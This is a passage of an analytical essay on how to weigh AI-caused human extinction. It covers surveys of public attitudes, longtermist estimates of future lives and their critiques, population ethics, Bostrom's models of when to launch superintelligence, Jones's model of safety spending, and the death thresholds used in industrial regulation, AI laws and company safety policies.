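| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder about the future | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples included 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 students. The smallest group had 71 people, all of whom considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

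Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate victims and forget about the long term. The zebra results support this, since most people feel less strongly about dead zebras than about dead humans. The sterility results are weaker evidence, because the American figure did not clearly differ from the figure for the basic version.

The two versions about the future are harder to interpret. The reminder included Parfit's own reason, so some participants may have answered as they thought the researchers wanted. Participants who saw the happy version read that life would be wonderful, but also that humanity would recover and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Any of these could have changed people's answers. Some participants who saw the basic version may have accepted Parfit's values but doubted that a world with 80% of its people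 dead would ever recover.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) repeated only the simplest part of this research in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. About 69% and 66% of people in two American samples, and 70% in a Chinese one, thought extinction within a century would be bad, compared with the 78% Schubert's team had found in the United States. Between 7% and 9% of people in the newer samples thought it would be good. Participants in these later studies did not compare Parfit's two gaps, so the evidence about them still comes from 2019.

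Coleman and his colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer in the first American sample was 30%, which amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths. In a later experiment, some participants first considered a danger to a city of a million people. This lowered their median answer for extinction to 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other participants, but they were no more willing to put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare or education. A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change people's priorities either. Perhaps many participants cared more about helping people already suffering, but the researchers didn't test this properly.

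### Adding people who have not been born

Utilitarians who agree with Parfit calculate the loss from extinction as the number of people killed plus the number who would otherwise have lived later.

The second term can be enormous. In 2003, Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that very advanced technology could support a vast population of happy people across the reachable universe, so each year of delay in developing it would lose a huge number of possible lives. He still concluded that utilitarians should care more about safety than speed. If such a civilisation would last a billion years, a ten-year delay loses only a hundred-millionth of it, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

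The most careful defence of counting future people comes from Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They argue that the effects of our most important decisions on the far future matter more than the effects on the present. They use three estimates of how many people, or other beings who matter as much, are still to come:

| Estimate | Beings still to come | A set of assumptions that gives it | Expected future lives lost at a 1% risk of extinction |
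|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 10^14 | 10 billion lives per century on Earth for a million years | 10^12 |
| Low | 10^18 | A one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system | 10^16 |
| Main | 10^24 | A one-in-a-trillion chance of filling the Milky Way | 10^22 |

In every row, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. Even in the first row, the expected loss of future lives is 12,500 times as large, so the deaths of everyone now alive are less than 0.01% of the total. Counting future lives also makes the difference between extinction and near-extinction far more important, because only extinction would certainly end the human future.

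The total now depends almost entirely on the number of future beings, which nobody knows even roughly. The first and last rows differ by a factor of ten billion. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a blog post defending work on existential risk, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) mentions an estimate of 10^52.

The choice of estimate can change which use of money does more good. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that spending $100 on finding the remaining large asteroids would add 0.3 future lives on their low estimate but only 0.00003 on their restricted one. The same money spent on bed nets would save 0.025 lives. Asteroid detection is therefore twelve times as effective as bed nets on the low estimate, but bed nets are about 800 times as effective as asteroid detection on the restricted one.

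Greaves and MacAskill think the average number of future lives should depend heavily on the largest possibilities. They estimate that a fully settled Milky Way would support 10^36 human lives, so even a 0.01% chance of settling it adds 10^32 to the average. A reader who finds this too speculative can still accept the restricted estimate, which doesn't require space travel but does require humanity to last for a million years.

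A calculation that counts only future humans leaves out the AI systems that might exist after human extinction. An AI system that killed everyone might settle the stars itself, and Greaves and MacAskill point out that it might create huge numbers of other AI systems whose wellbeing would matter. If those systems were conscious and lived good lives, human extinction would not leave an empty universe, but if they suffered, the result could be worse than an empty universe.

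### How long would humanity last anyway?

Preventing extinction this century doesn't guarantee humanity another million years, because something else might kill everyone in the next century. Thorstad (2024), *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes this one of its main objections to the usual longtermist calculations.

Suppose the risk of extinction from all causes is 20% in every century, which is close to what some longtermists have estimated for this one. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving one century, a 64% chance of surviving two, and about a 51% chance of surviving three. Adding up these chances gives the average number of centuries still to come:

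0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4

In general, if the risk per century is r, the average is (1 − r) ÷ r. With 10 billion lives per century, this gives:

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected centuries | Expected future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 40 billion |
| 1% | 99 | About 1 trillion |
| 0.1% | 999 | About 10 trillion |

At a 20% risk, the restricted estimate of 100 trillion future lives shrinks by a factor of 2,500, to 40 billion. Extinction today would then mean 8 billion deaths and the loss of those 40 billion future lives, so it would be six times as bad as the deaths alone. If the survivors of Parfit's 99% war were sure to recover, his second gap would be about five times the first. He would still be right that the second gap is larger, but the difference would be much smaller than with 100 trillion future lives.

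In the same model, removing all risk of extinction for the next hundred years adds one expected century, or 10 billion lives, if the risk then returns to its previous level, whatever that level is. With a 20% risk per century, humanity can expect to survive four centuries. If this century were safe, humanity would be certain to survive it and could expect four more after it, for a total of five. With a 1% risk, the total would rise from 99 centuries to 100. A person who thinks extinction is very likely therefore has no more reason to value a safe century than a person who thinks it is unlikely, as long as the risk always returns.

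Thorstad also objects to Bostrom's calculation that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Bostrom imagined a population of a billion on Earth for another billion years. If each person lived for a century, there would be 10^16 future lives, and a hundred-millionth of that is 100 million. But counting all 10^16 lives assumes that humanity, after avoiding extinction, would be safe for the whole billion years.

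For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to fall below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20%. People today may be able to reduce the risk in their own century, but they have much less influence over the risk a million centuries from now.

Thorstad's other objection is that the population may shrink. He cites the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who estimate that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman. At that rate, each generation would be about a fifth smaller than the last, so all later generations together would be only about four times as large as the present one. A 20% risk of extinction in each generation would give the same expected total, but a population can shrink this way without anyone dying early.

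This projection depends on people having small families for many centuries, through social changes nobody can foresee, and demographers are much more confident about the next few decades. But the assumption of 10 billion lives per century for a million years is at least as speculative, so longtermists can't treat it as a cautious minimum.

### Is the danger temporary?

One reader of Thorstad's argument complained, in *There's a typo in the title of this post*, that these are not mistakes in moral mathematics, because Thorstad disputes assumptions about future risk and population, not the moral principle of adding up everyone's wellbeing. That description is fair, but an assumption that changes the result 2,500-fold matters as much as a moral principle.

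A more important reply is that the risk may not return every century. Humanity may be going through an unusually dangerous period, and the risk may soon fall to a permanently low level. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after that. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and if it does, it can expect 999 more. That makes 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 centuries on average. Removing this century's risk would raise the average to 1,000, a gain of 200 centuries, or 2 trillion lives, compared with a gain of one century under the constant 20% risk.

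Any claim that the risk would fall so far and stay there needs an explanation. Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but a hostile AI could follow people into space. A friendly superintelligence might protect people from many other dangers. Greaves and MacAskill think a superintelligent ruler could stay in power for as long as civilisation lasts, since it wouldn't age and could copy itself. If so, people might face the risk of an AI takeover only once, and the outcome could last. But this depends on what such systems could do, and it gives little reason to expect the danger to pass if nobody builds them.

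Longtermists can also reply that they needn't be sure the danger is temporary. Someone who is 90% confident in a constant 20% risk, and gives a 10% chance to the temporary danger just described, should expect 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 800 = about 84 centuries. Almost all of that comes from the possibility they think unlikely. This is the correct way to take an average, but small changes in confidence can change the result a lot. At 99% confidence in the constant risk, the figure falls to about 12 centuries. Adding a tiny chance of settling the galaxy would raise it enormously, and a critic could then reasonably accuse longtermists of fanaticism.

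### Is it bad if happy people are never born?

These estimates matter only if a life that never begins is a loss. In 1973, the philosopher Jan Narveson argued that we have a moral reason to make existing people happy, but that creating happy people is morally neutral. A couple who decide not to have a child don't wrong the child they might have had, even if that child would have been happy.

This neutrality fits the person-affecting view, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but it would not be worse for those who would have been born afterwards, because they would never exist. Thorstad accepts that neutrality might defeat the case for preventing extinction even when the number of future lives at stake is astronomical, since if the absence of one happy life doesn't matter,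 neither does the absence of 10^24.

The public seems undecided about whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. When Schubert and his colleagues put the question to Americans, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely).

Parfit's main objection to the person-affecting view is the non-identity problem. Suppose a country chooses a risky kind of nuclear energy, and centuries later buried waste kills thousands of people. The choice also changes how people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations nobody alive would have existed if the country had chosen differently. The victims have lives worth living and would otherwise never have been born, so the choice wasn't worse for them. People who hold the person-affecting view therefore have trouble explaining why it was wrong.

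Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to suffer terribly. Defenders of neutrality must also explain, then, why creating a miserable person is wrong if creating a happy one does no good. The philosopher Johann Frick compares having a child to making a promise. People should keep the promises they make, but they have no duty to make extra promises just to keep them. Similarly, parents should make sure that any child they have lives well, but they needn't have a child to create a good life.

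Neutrality can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose a couple could have no child, have a child with a good life, or have the same child with an even better life. If having no child is exactly as good as each of the other options, then the good life and the better life are equally good, which is plainly false. Defenders can answer that having a child is not better than, worse than or exactly as good as having none, because the options can't be compared. But then they may also be unable to compare extinction with survival when only future people are at stake.

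The opposite view, called the total view, holds that only the total amount of wellbeing matters. It implies that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than billions of people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He spent much of his book looking for a theory that would avoid it and also solve the non-identity problem, and admitted that he had failed. Greaves and MacAskill think their argument still holds under several different assumptions about population ethics, but a person who finds the total view implausible has a good reason not to treat future lives as decisive.

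If the person-affecting view is right, extinction today would still mean 8 billion deaths and about 360 billion lost years of life. On that view, Parfit's 100% war would be worse than his 99% war mainly because it would kill another 80 million people, so counting deaths would capture most of the difference.

Under neutrality, the deaths of people who are not yet born can also count. Someone born in 2050 and killed by AI in 2080 would have existed and lost decades of life. Expected deaths up to 2100 therefore include many future people whom most versions of the person-affecting view would count.

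### Losses other than lives

If everyone became permanently sterile, humanity would die out, but today's people could all live to old age, and the expected deaths from the event would be zero. In the sterility version of Parfit's question, 47% of the British participants still thought the gap between 80% and 100% sterility was the larger one.

Part of the harm would fall on people already alive. Many would never have the children they wanted, and the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that many present activities would also lose their point. A researcher might see little reason to spend thirty years on a cancer treatment if hardly anyone would be left to use it.

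*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a paper on the economics of extinction risk, points out that civilisation lasts because people die at different times, so each generation can teach the next. If everyone died together, human history and heritage would be lost as well. In the paper's model, having children can partly make up for people's own deaths, but not for the risk that everyone will die. A higher risk of extinction therefore makes people more inclined to consume now instead of investing in the future, which may weaken their reasons to spend money on preventing extinction.

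These losses matter to the public. Coleman's participants said their strongest reasons for thinking extinction would be bad included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. An AI trained on human writing might preserve much of the record after people were gone, but that record wouldn't replace the progress people have yet to make, which Parfit includes in his "ideal goods".

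Frick thinks humanity's survival is valuable in itself, apart from the happiness of the people who would be born. Someone who agrees can be neutral about creating each extra person and still think extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths. This view doesn't determine how much worse, and there is no accepted way to convert the end of a species or a culture into a number of lives.

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity could also wipe out whole peoples and their cultures if the deaths were concentrated in a few regions. Some critics cited in *Extinction of the human species* argue that concern about humanity as a whole distracts from disasters already affecting marginalised and indigenous peoples. For a small community that has lost its land and most of its speakers, the end of its language and traditions may be as permanent as extinction, even if the deaths add very little to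 the global toll.

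## What do the figures imply for speed, spending and safety limits?

Governments and companies could respond to an estimate of expected deaths by slowing AI development, paying for more safety research, or refusing to allow systems above some level of risk. The estimate alone isn't enough to decide what they should do, because slowing down might delay new medicines, safety research takes money from other uses, and someone has to decide how much risk is too much.

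### The deaths that AI might prevent

About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently advanced AI might prevent many of these deaths by curing diseases and slowing or reversing ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs this potential benefit against the risk that AI kills everyone. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. His calculations count only people who are already alive, in line with the person-affecting view.

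About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. If AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would save lives on average only if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points. If that risk were 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, no delay longer than six months would save lives on average, even if it removed the risk completely. At the AI experts' 3%, the limit would be just under four years. If AI could prevent only a tenth of deaths, both limits would be ten times as long.

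Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it. If the launch succeeds, everyone's risk of dying falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a risk of failure x, launching raises average life expectancy if:

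(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. At 97%, the average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, two more than without AI, even though there is a 97% chance that everyone dies immediately.

The 97% depends heavily on two assumptions: that the medical gains are enormous, and that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Bostrom also tries discounting future years, in one version at 3% a year. The 40 years are then worth about 18 years at today's value, and the 1,400 years only about 33. The table gives the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching, according to his equations:

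| Assumptions about life after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, no discounting | 97% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discounting | 44% |
| 1,400 years, each twice as good as now, 3% discounting | 72% |
| 60 years, no discounting | 33% |
| 60 years, 3% discounting | 15% |

People may also value extra years less as they get more of them. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom allows for this with a curve from research on health choices. If we apply that curve to undiscounted lifespans, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. That lowers the 97% only to about 93%, so discounting has a much larger effect.

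### How long should people wait?

Nobody has to choose between now and never, since waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, while people keep dying of other causes. Launching becomes the best choice once the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1 ÷ 1,400, or 0.07%), and r measures how fast the risk is falling. If it falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the answer is 19%. The formula gives these waiting times without discounting:

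| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

When safety improves quickly, the risk soon becomes low enough to launch. When it improves very slowly, waiting barely lowers the risk, so in the model it is often best to launch at once. The longest waits occur when the initial risk is high and falls at a moderate or slow pace.

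If launching an AI today carries a 50% risk of killing everyone, the launch has 4 billion expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Now assume that the risk falls by a tenth of its value each year. If people wait 9.4 years, about 1.7 billion of those now alive die of other causes first, and the launch then has about 1.2 billion expected deaths among the rest. Waiting raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

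Discounting usually lengthens the best wait before launch. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is 2.6 years instead of eight months. With a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait, because people lose more by postponing the improvement.

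The model also overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, over three times the actual number. Bostrom chose the rate to give the right average lifespan, but most people alive today are young enough that their deaths will come later. With today's death rate, a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting about ten years, rather than the eight months the model gives. His later models use the same 2.5%, so they have the same bias towards haste.

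### When to pause

In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety improves fastest just after developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they release it widely, when researchers could test the real system and use it to help with their work. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and pausing there, often for months or a few years, depending on what the tests find. This advice would be useful only if developers were willing to delay a system that kept failing its tests.

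*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a similar choice. Safety research during a pause makes later development safer, but the laboratory still faces some danger while doing it. In one example, returns diminish so much that a 12-month pause achieves only as much as about 7.5 months of research at the initial rate, yet it still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

Competition could make such a pause difficult. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models developers who race for a prize while sharing the danger. The chance of catastrophe is 75% if they race and 6% if they coordinate, but coordination lengthens the transition from 18 months to 69. During the extra 51 months, about 260 million people would die of all causes at today's rate. If the catastrophe killed everyone, coordination would prevent about 5.5 billion expected deaths.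 If the developers could agree to wait only 12 extra months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. These results depend on the risks assumed in the model, but they show how a delay could prevent far more deaths than would occur during it.

Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. Development might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously fast once it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He considers a pause by a leading developer less risky in these respects than a government ban. But it could last only until a competitor caught up, and he thinks the current lead is a few months at most.

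### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Most people would have no say in whether a company launched superintelligence, whereas a patient can refuse surgery. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that developers should get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before a launch. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

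Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper. He has replied to critics that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view the whole of morality, and that the 97% is the point at which average life expectancy stops rising, not a risk he calls acceptable. He also writes in the paper that its models don't imply any particular policy. Häggström thinks these qualifications let Bostrom avoid responsibility for a conclusion that policymakers might take literally. The qualifications are real, but Bostrom also says that building superintelligence "reasonably soon" would raise individual life expectancy, and readers could easily take that as advice.

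Another critic described a different bargain, in which 97% of people certainly die and the other 3% each live 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same as in Bostrom's gamble, yet hardly anyone would defend this bargain. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a risky technology to develop, and that many people object to such unequal results. Both replies are reasonable, but they also show that average life expectancy alone isn't enough to settle the question.

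The same problem arises if only some people get the new treatments. Suppose one person in ten gained 1,400 years and the other nine kept their 40. The average would be 176 years, and launching would still raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77%. But nine out of ten people would risk their lives for no medical benefit.

Bostrom says that people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off usually shortens the best delay. Someone who considers about seventy years a full life would want to wait longer, to protect the young. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the poor health that often comes with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

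Counting future generations also favours waiting. In the example where a 50% risk falls by a tenth each year, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect those born later could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%. Bostrom's earlier work, which counted future lives, favoured safety over speed, and he left a new analysis of that kind for later.

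The medical gains are uncertain too, and superintelligence may not be the only way to get them. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might be best to wait 50 years. Some critics think he should have estimated how likely such a slowdown is. A small chance wouldn't change the answer much, but a good chance would make haste harder to justify.

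### What is it worth to avoid a 1% risk?

To decide how much to spend on road safety or clean air, governments often use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they will spend to prevent one expected death. Suppose 100,000 people each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, and each would pay $100 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That figure isn't the price of a particular person's life, and someone who would pay $100 to avoid a tiny risk wouldn't agree to die for $10 million.

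In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies this method to AI. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million or more, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of US economic output per head, about $85,000. Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though he accepts that this may not have been the right amount.

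The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, but safety spending might remove only some of it. Jones therefore uses a formula for the best share of income to spend, s:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of a life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years of the average American's consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 1.8% of their income.

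In Jones's full model, the baseline is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. No amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's national output would remove half of that half, and each further year's output would remove half of what was left. The best choice in the model is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The result changes with the assumptions:

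| Change to the baseline | Best annual spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one more generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third. In his equations, spending nothing is best if the risk is as low as 0.1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

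### Does the 15.8% add up?

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value per life it starts from. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would cut their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which at that value is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of the cost.

The reason appears to be a mismatch of units. The equations give people credit for ten years of safety spending but, when they compare its cost with the value of a life, charge them for only one. If both sides count all ten years, the same assumptions give very different results:

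| Risk of extinction over ten years | Best annual spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 3% | About 2.6% |
| 5% | About 8% |
| 10% | 15.8% |

The argument for very high spending therefore requires a risk much higher than 1%, or safety work more effective than Jones assumed. Counting the lives saved in other countries, or sharing the cost with them, would also strengthen it. In the published version of his paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers.

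His simpler argument about the $100,000 doesn't depend on these equations. Spending 1% of US output for one year costs about $850 per person. At $10 million per life, that is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.0085 percentage points, or about 1 in 12,000. As with donations to AI safety, it is hard to know whether any programme would lower the risk that much.

According to Jones, a chapter by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley subtitled *Longtermism's Limited Role* argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify spending large sums on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations count for nothing. Their argument is less demanding than Jones's, because a government only has to fund projects whose benefits exceed their costs, rather than find the ideal share of national output to spend. For example, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage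 points would prevent about 340,000 expected deaths in the United States. At $10 million each, that is worth $3.4 trillion, so a project that achieved it for $400 billion would easily pass the cost-benefit test.

The same method gives odd results when applied to the whole world. A 1% risk of death for 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths. At the American figure, preventing them would be worth $800 trillion, about seven times the world's annual output. People in poorer countries can't pay as much as Americans would, and economists usually estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, not from the possible death of everyone. The method works best for deciding whether a modest reduction in risk is worth its cost.

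### How other industries limit deadly accidents

Regulators in some industries set limits on risk instead of asking how much each reduction is worth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

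Unlike those limits, others depend on how many people an accident kills. Britain's nuclear regulator has a separate target for accidents that kill 100 or more people, with an upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year. Some regulators draw the limit as a line on a graph, with the number of deaths along the bottom and the highest acceptable annual frequency up the side. The slope of the line determines how much stricter the limit becomes as the number of deaths rises.

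The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages many large dams, uses a guideline of 0.001 expected deaths a year. A failure that would kill ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. A Dutch guideline for sites with hazardous chemicals is much stricter about large accidents, which must be a hundred times as rare if they kill ten times as many people:

| Number of deaths | US dam guideline, chance per year | Dutch chemical guideline, chance per year |
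|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

Under the dam guideline, an accident that would kill 1,000 people is allowed as many expected deaths as one that would kill ten. Under the Dutch guideline, it is allowed only a hundredth as many. One reason for a rule like the Dutch one is catastrophe aversion. Another is that a large accident can overwhelm hospitals and emergency services, causing deaths that the original estimate left out.

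Regulators disagree widely about how strict to be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million a year in Britain, for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion a year in Switzerland, for fixed installations and tunnels.

Estimates of AI risk are far above these limits. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is 50 times the British figure, even though extinction would kill 8 million times as many people. Extending the dam guideline to 8 billion deaths would give a limit of about 1 in 8 trillion a year, and the superforecasters' estimate is roughly 400 million times higher. The guideline was not designed for human extinction, but most forecasters' estimates would exceed even a much looser limit.

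Supporters of faster development could answer that AI, unlike a dam, offers a chance of curing most diseases. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators can reasonably accept more risk from an activity with greater benefits, but they point out that benefits such as scientific discoveries are very hard to compare with possible deaths. Maritime regulators compared lives with company revenues, using aviation as their model, but an AI company's revenue might leave out much of the good its research did.

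### Death counts in AI laws and company policies

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly by the number of victims. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies have used higher figures in their own policies:

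| Law or policy | Number of people | Financial alternative |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in 2025 | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
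| Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

New York later amended its law to follow California's more closely. Unlike the limits for dams and chemical sites, none of these numbers comes with a maximum probability, so California's SB 53 doesn't set a rule for whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of 51 deaths is acceptable. It mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents.

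The legal thresholds are also far below the 2022 forecasting tournament's definition of a global catastrophe, which was the death of a tenth of humanity. Today that would be about 16 million times the 51 deaths needed under SB 53. A low threshold makes sense for deciding which dangers companies must watch for, since smaller disasters could give warning of larger ones.

### Why companies test capabilities instead

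Most AI companies' safety policies are based on what a system can do, not on a maximum number of expected deaths. For example, a policy might require stronger protections once a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues call this a capability threshold, as distinct from a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm.

Companies can test a model's capabilities directly. To estimate a risk, they would also need to know how many people want to carry out an attack, whether those people could get access to the model, and how well society could respond. They would have few past disasters to base the estimate on. Companies might also choose low estimates to stay within a limit, and outsiders would have trouble proving them wrong.

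Nobody knows how many expected deaths a capability threshold allows unless someone estimates the risk at that point. The policies that Koessler and colleagues reviewed in 2024 seemed to be based mostly on whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and little on how likely that harm was. A company might therefore be much stricter about one danger than about another equally serious one.

They recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would exceed it without further protections. For example, the Centre for the Governance of AI's model of bioterrorism estimated that more capable AI would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. A regulator who wanted to allow no more than 100 of these would need safeguards that removed more than 99% of the increase. If the estimate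 were ten times too high, removing about 92% would be enough.

A limit also has to specify what it covers. If ten developers could each impose a 1-in-a-million risk every year, the total risk would be about 1 in 100,000 a year. US regulators faced a similar problem with rocket launches and replaced separate limits for explosions, toxic releases and falling debris with one limit for all three.

A safety limit can apply to the total risk or only to the risk that a new model adds. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count the added risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. But if every company measures added risk against what its competitors have already released, each new model may seem to add very little, even as the total risk keeps rising.
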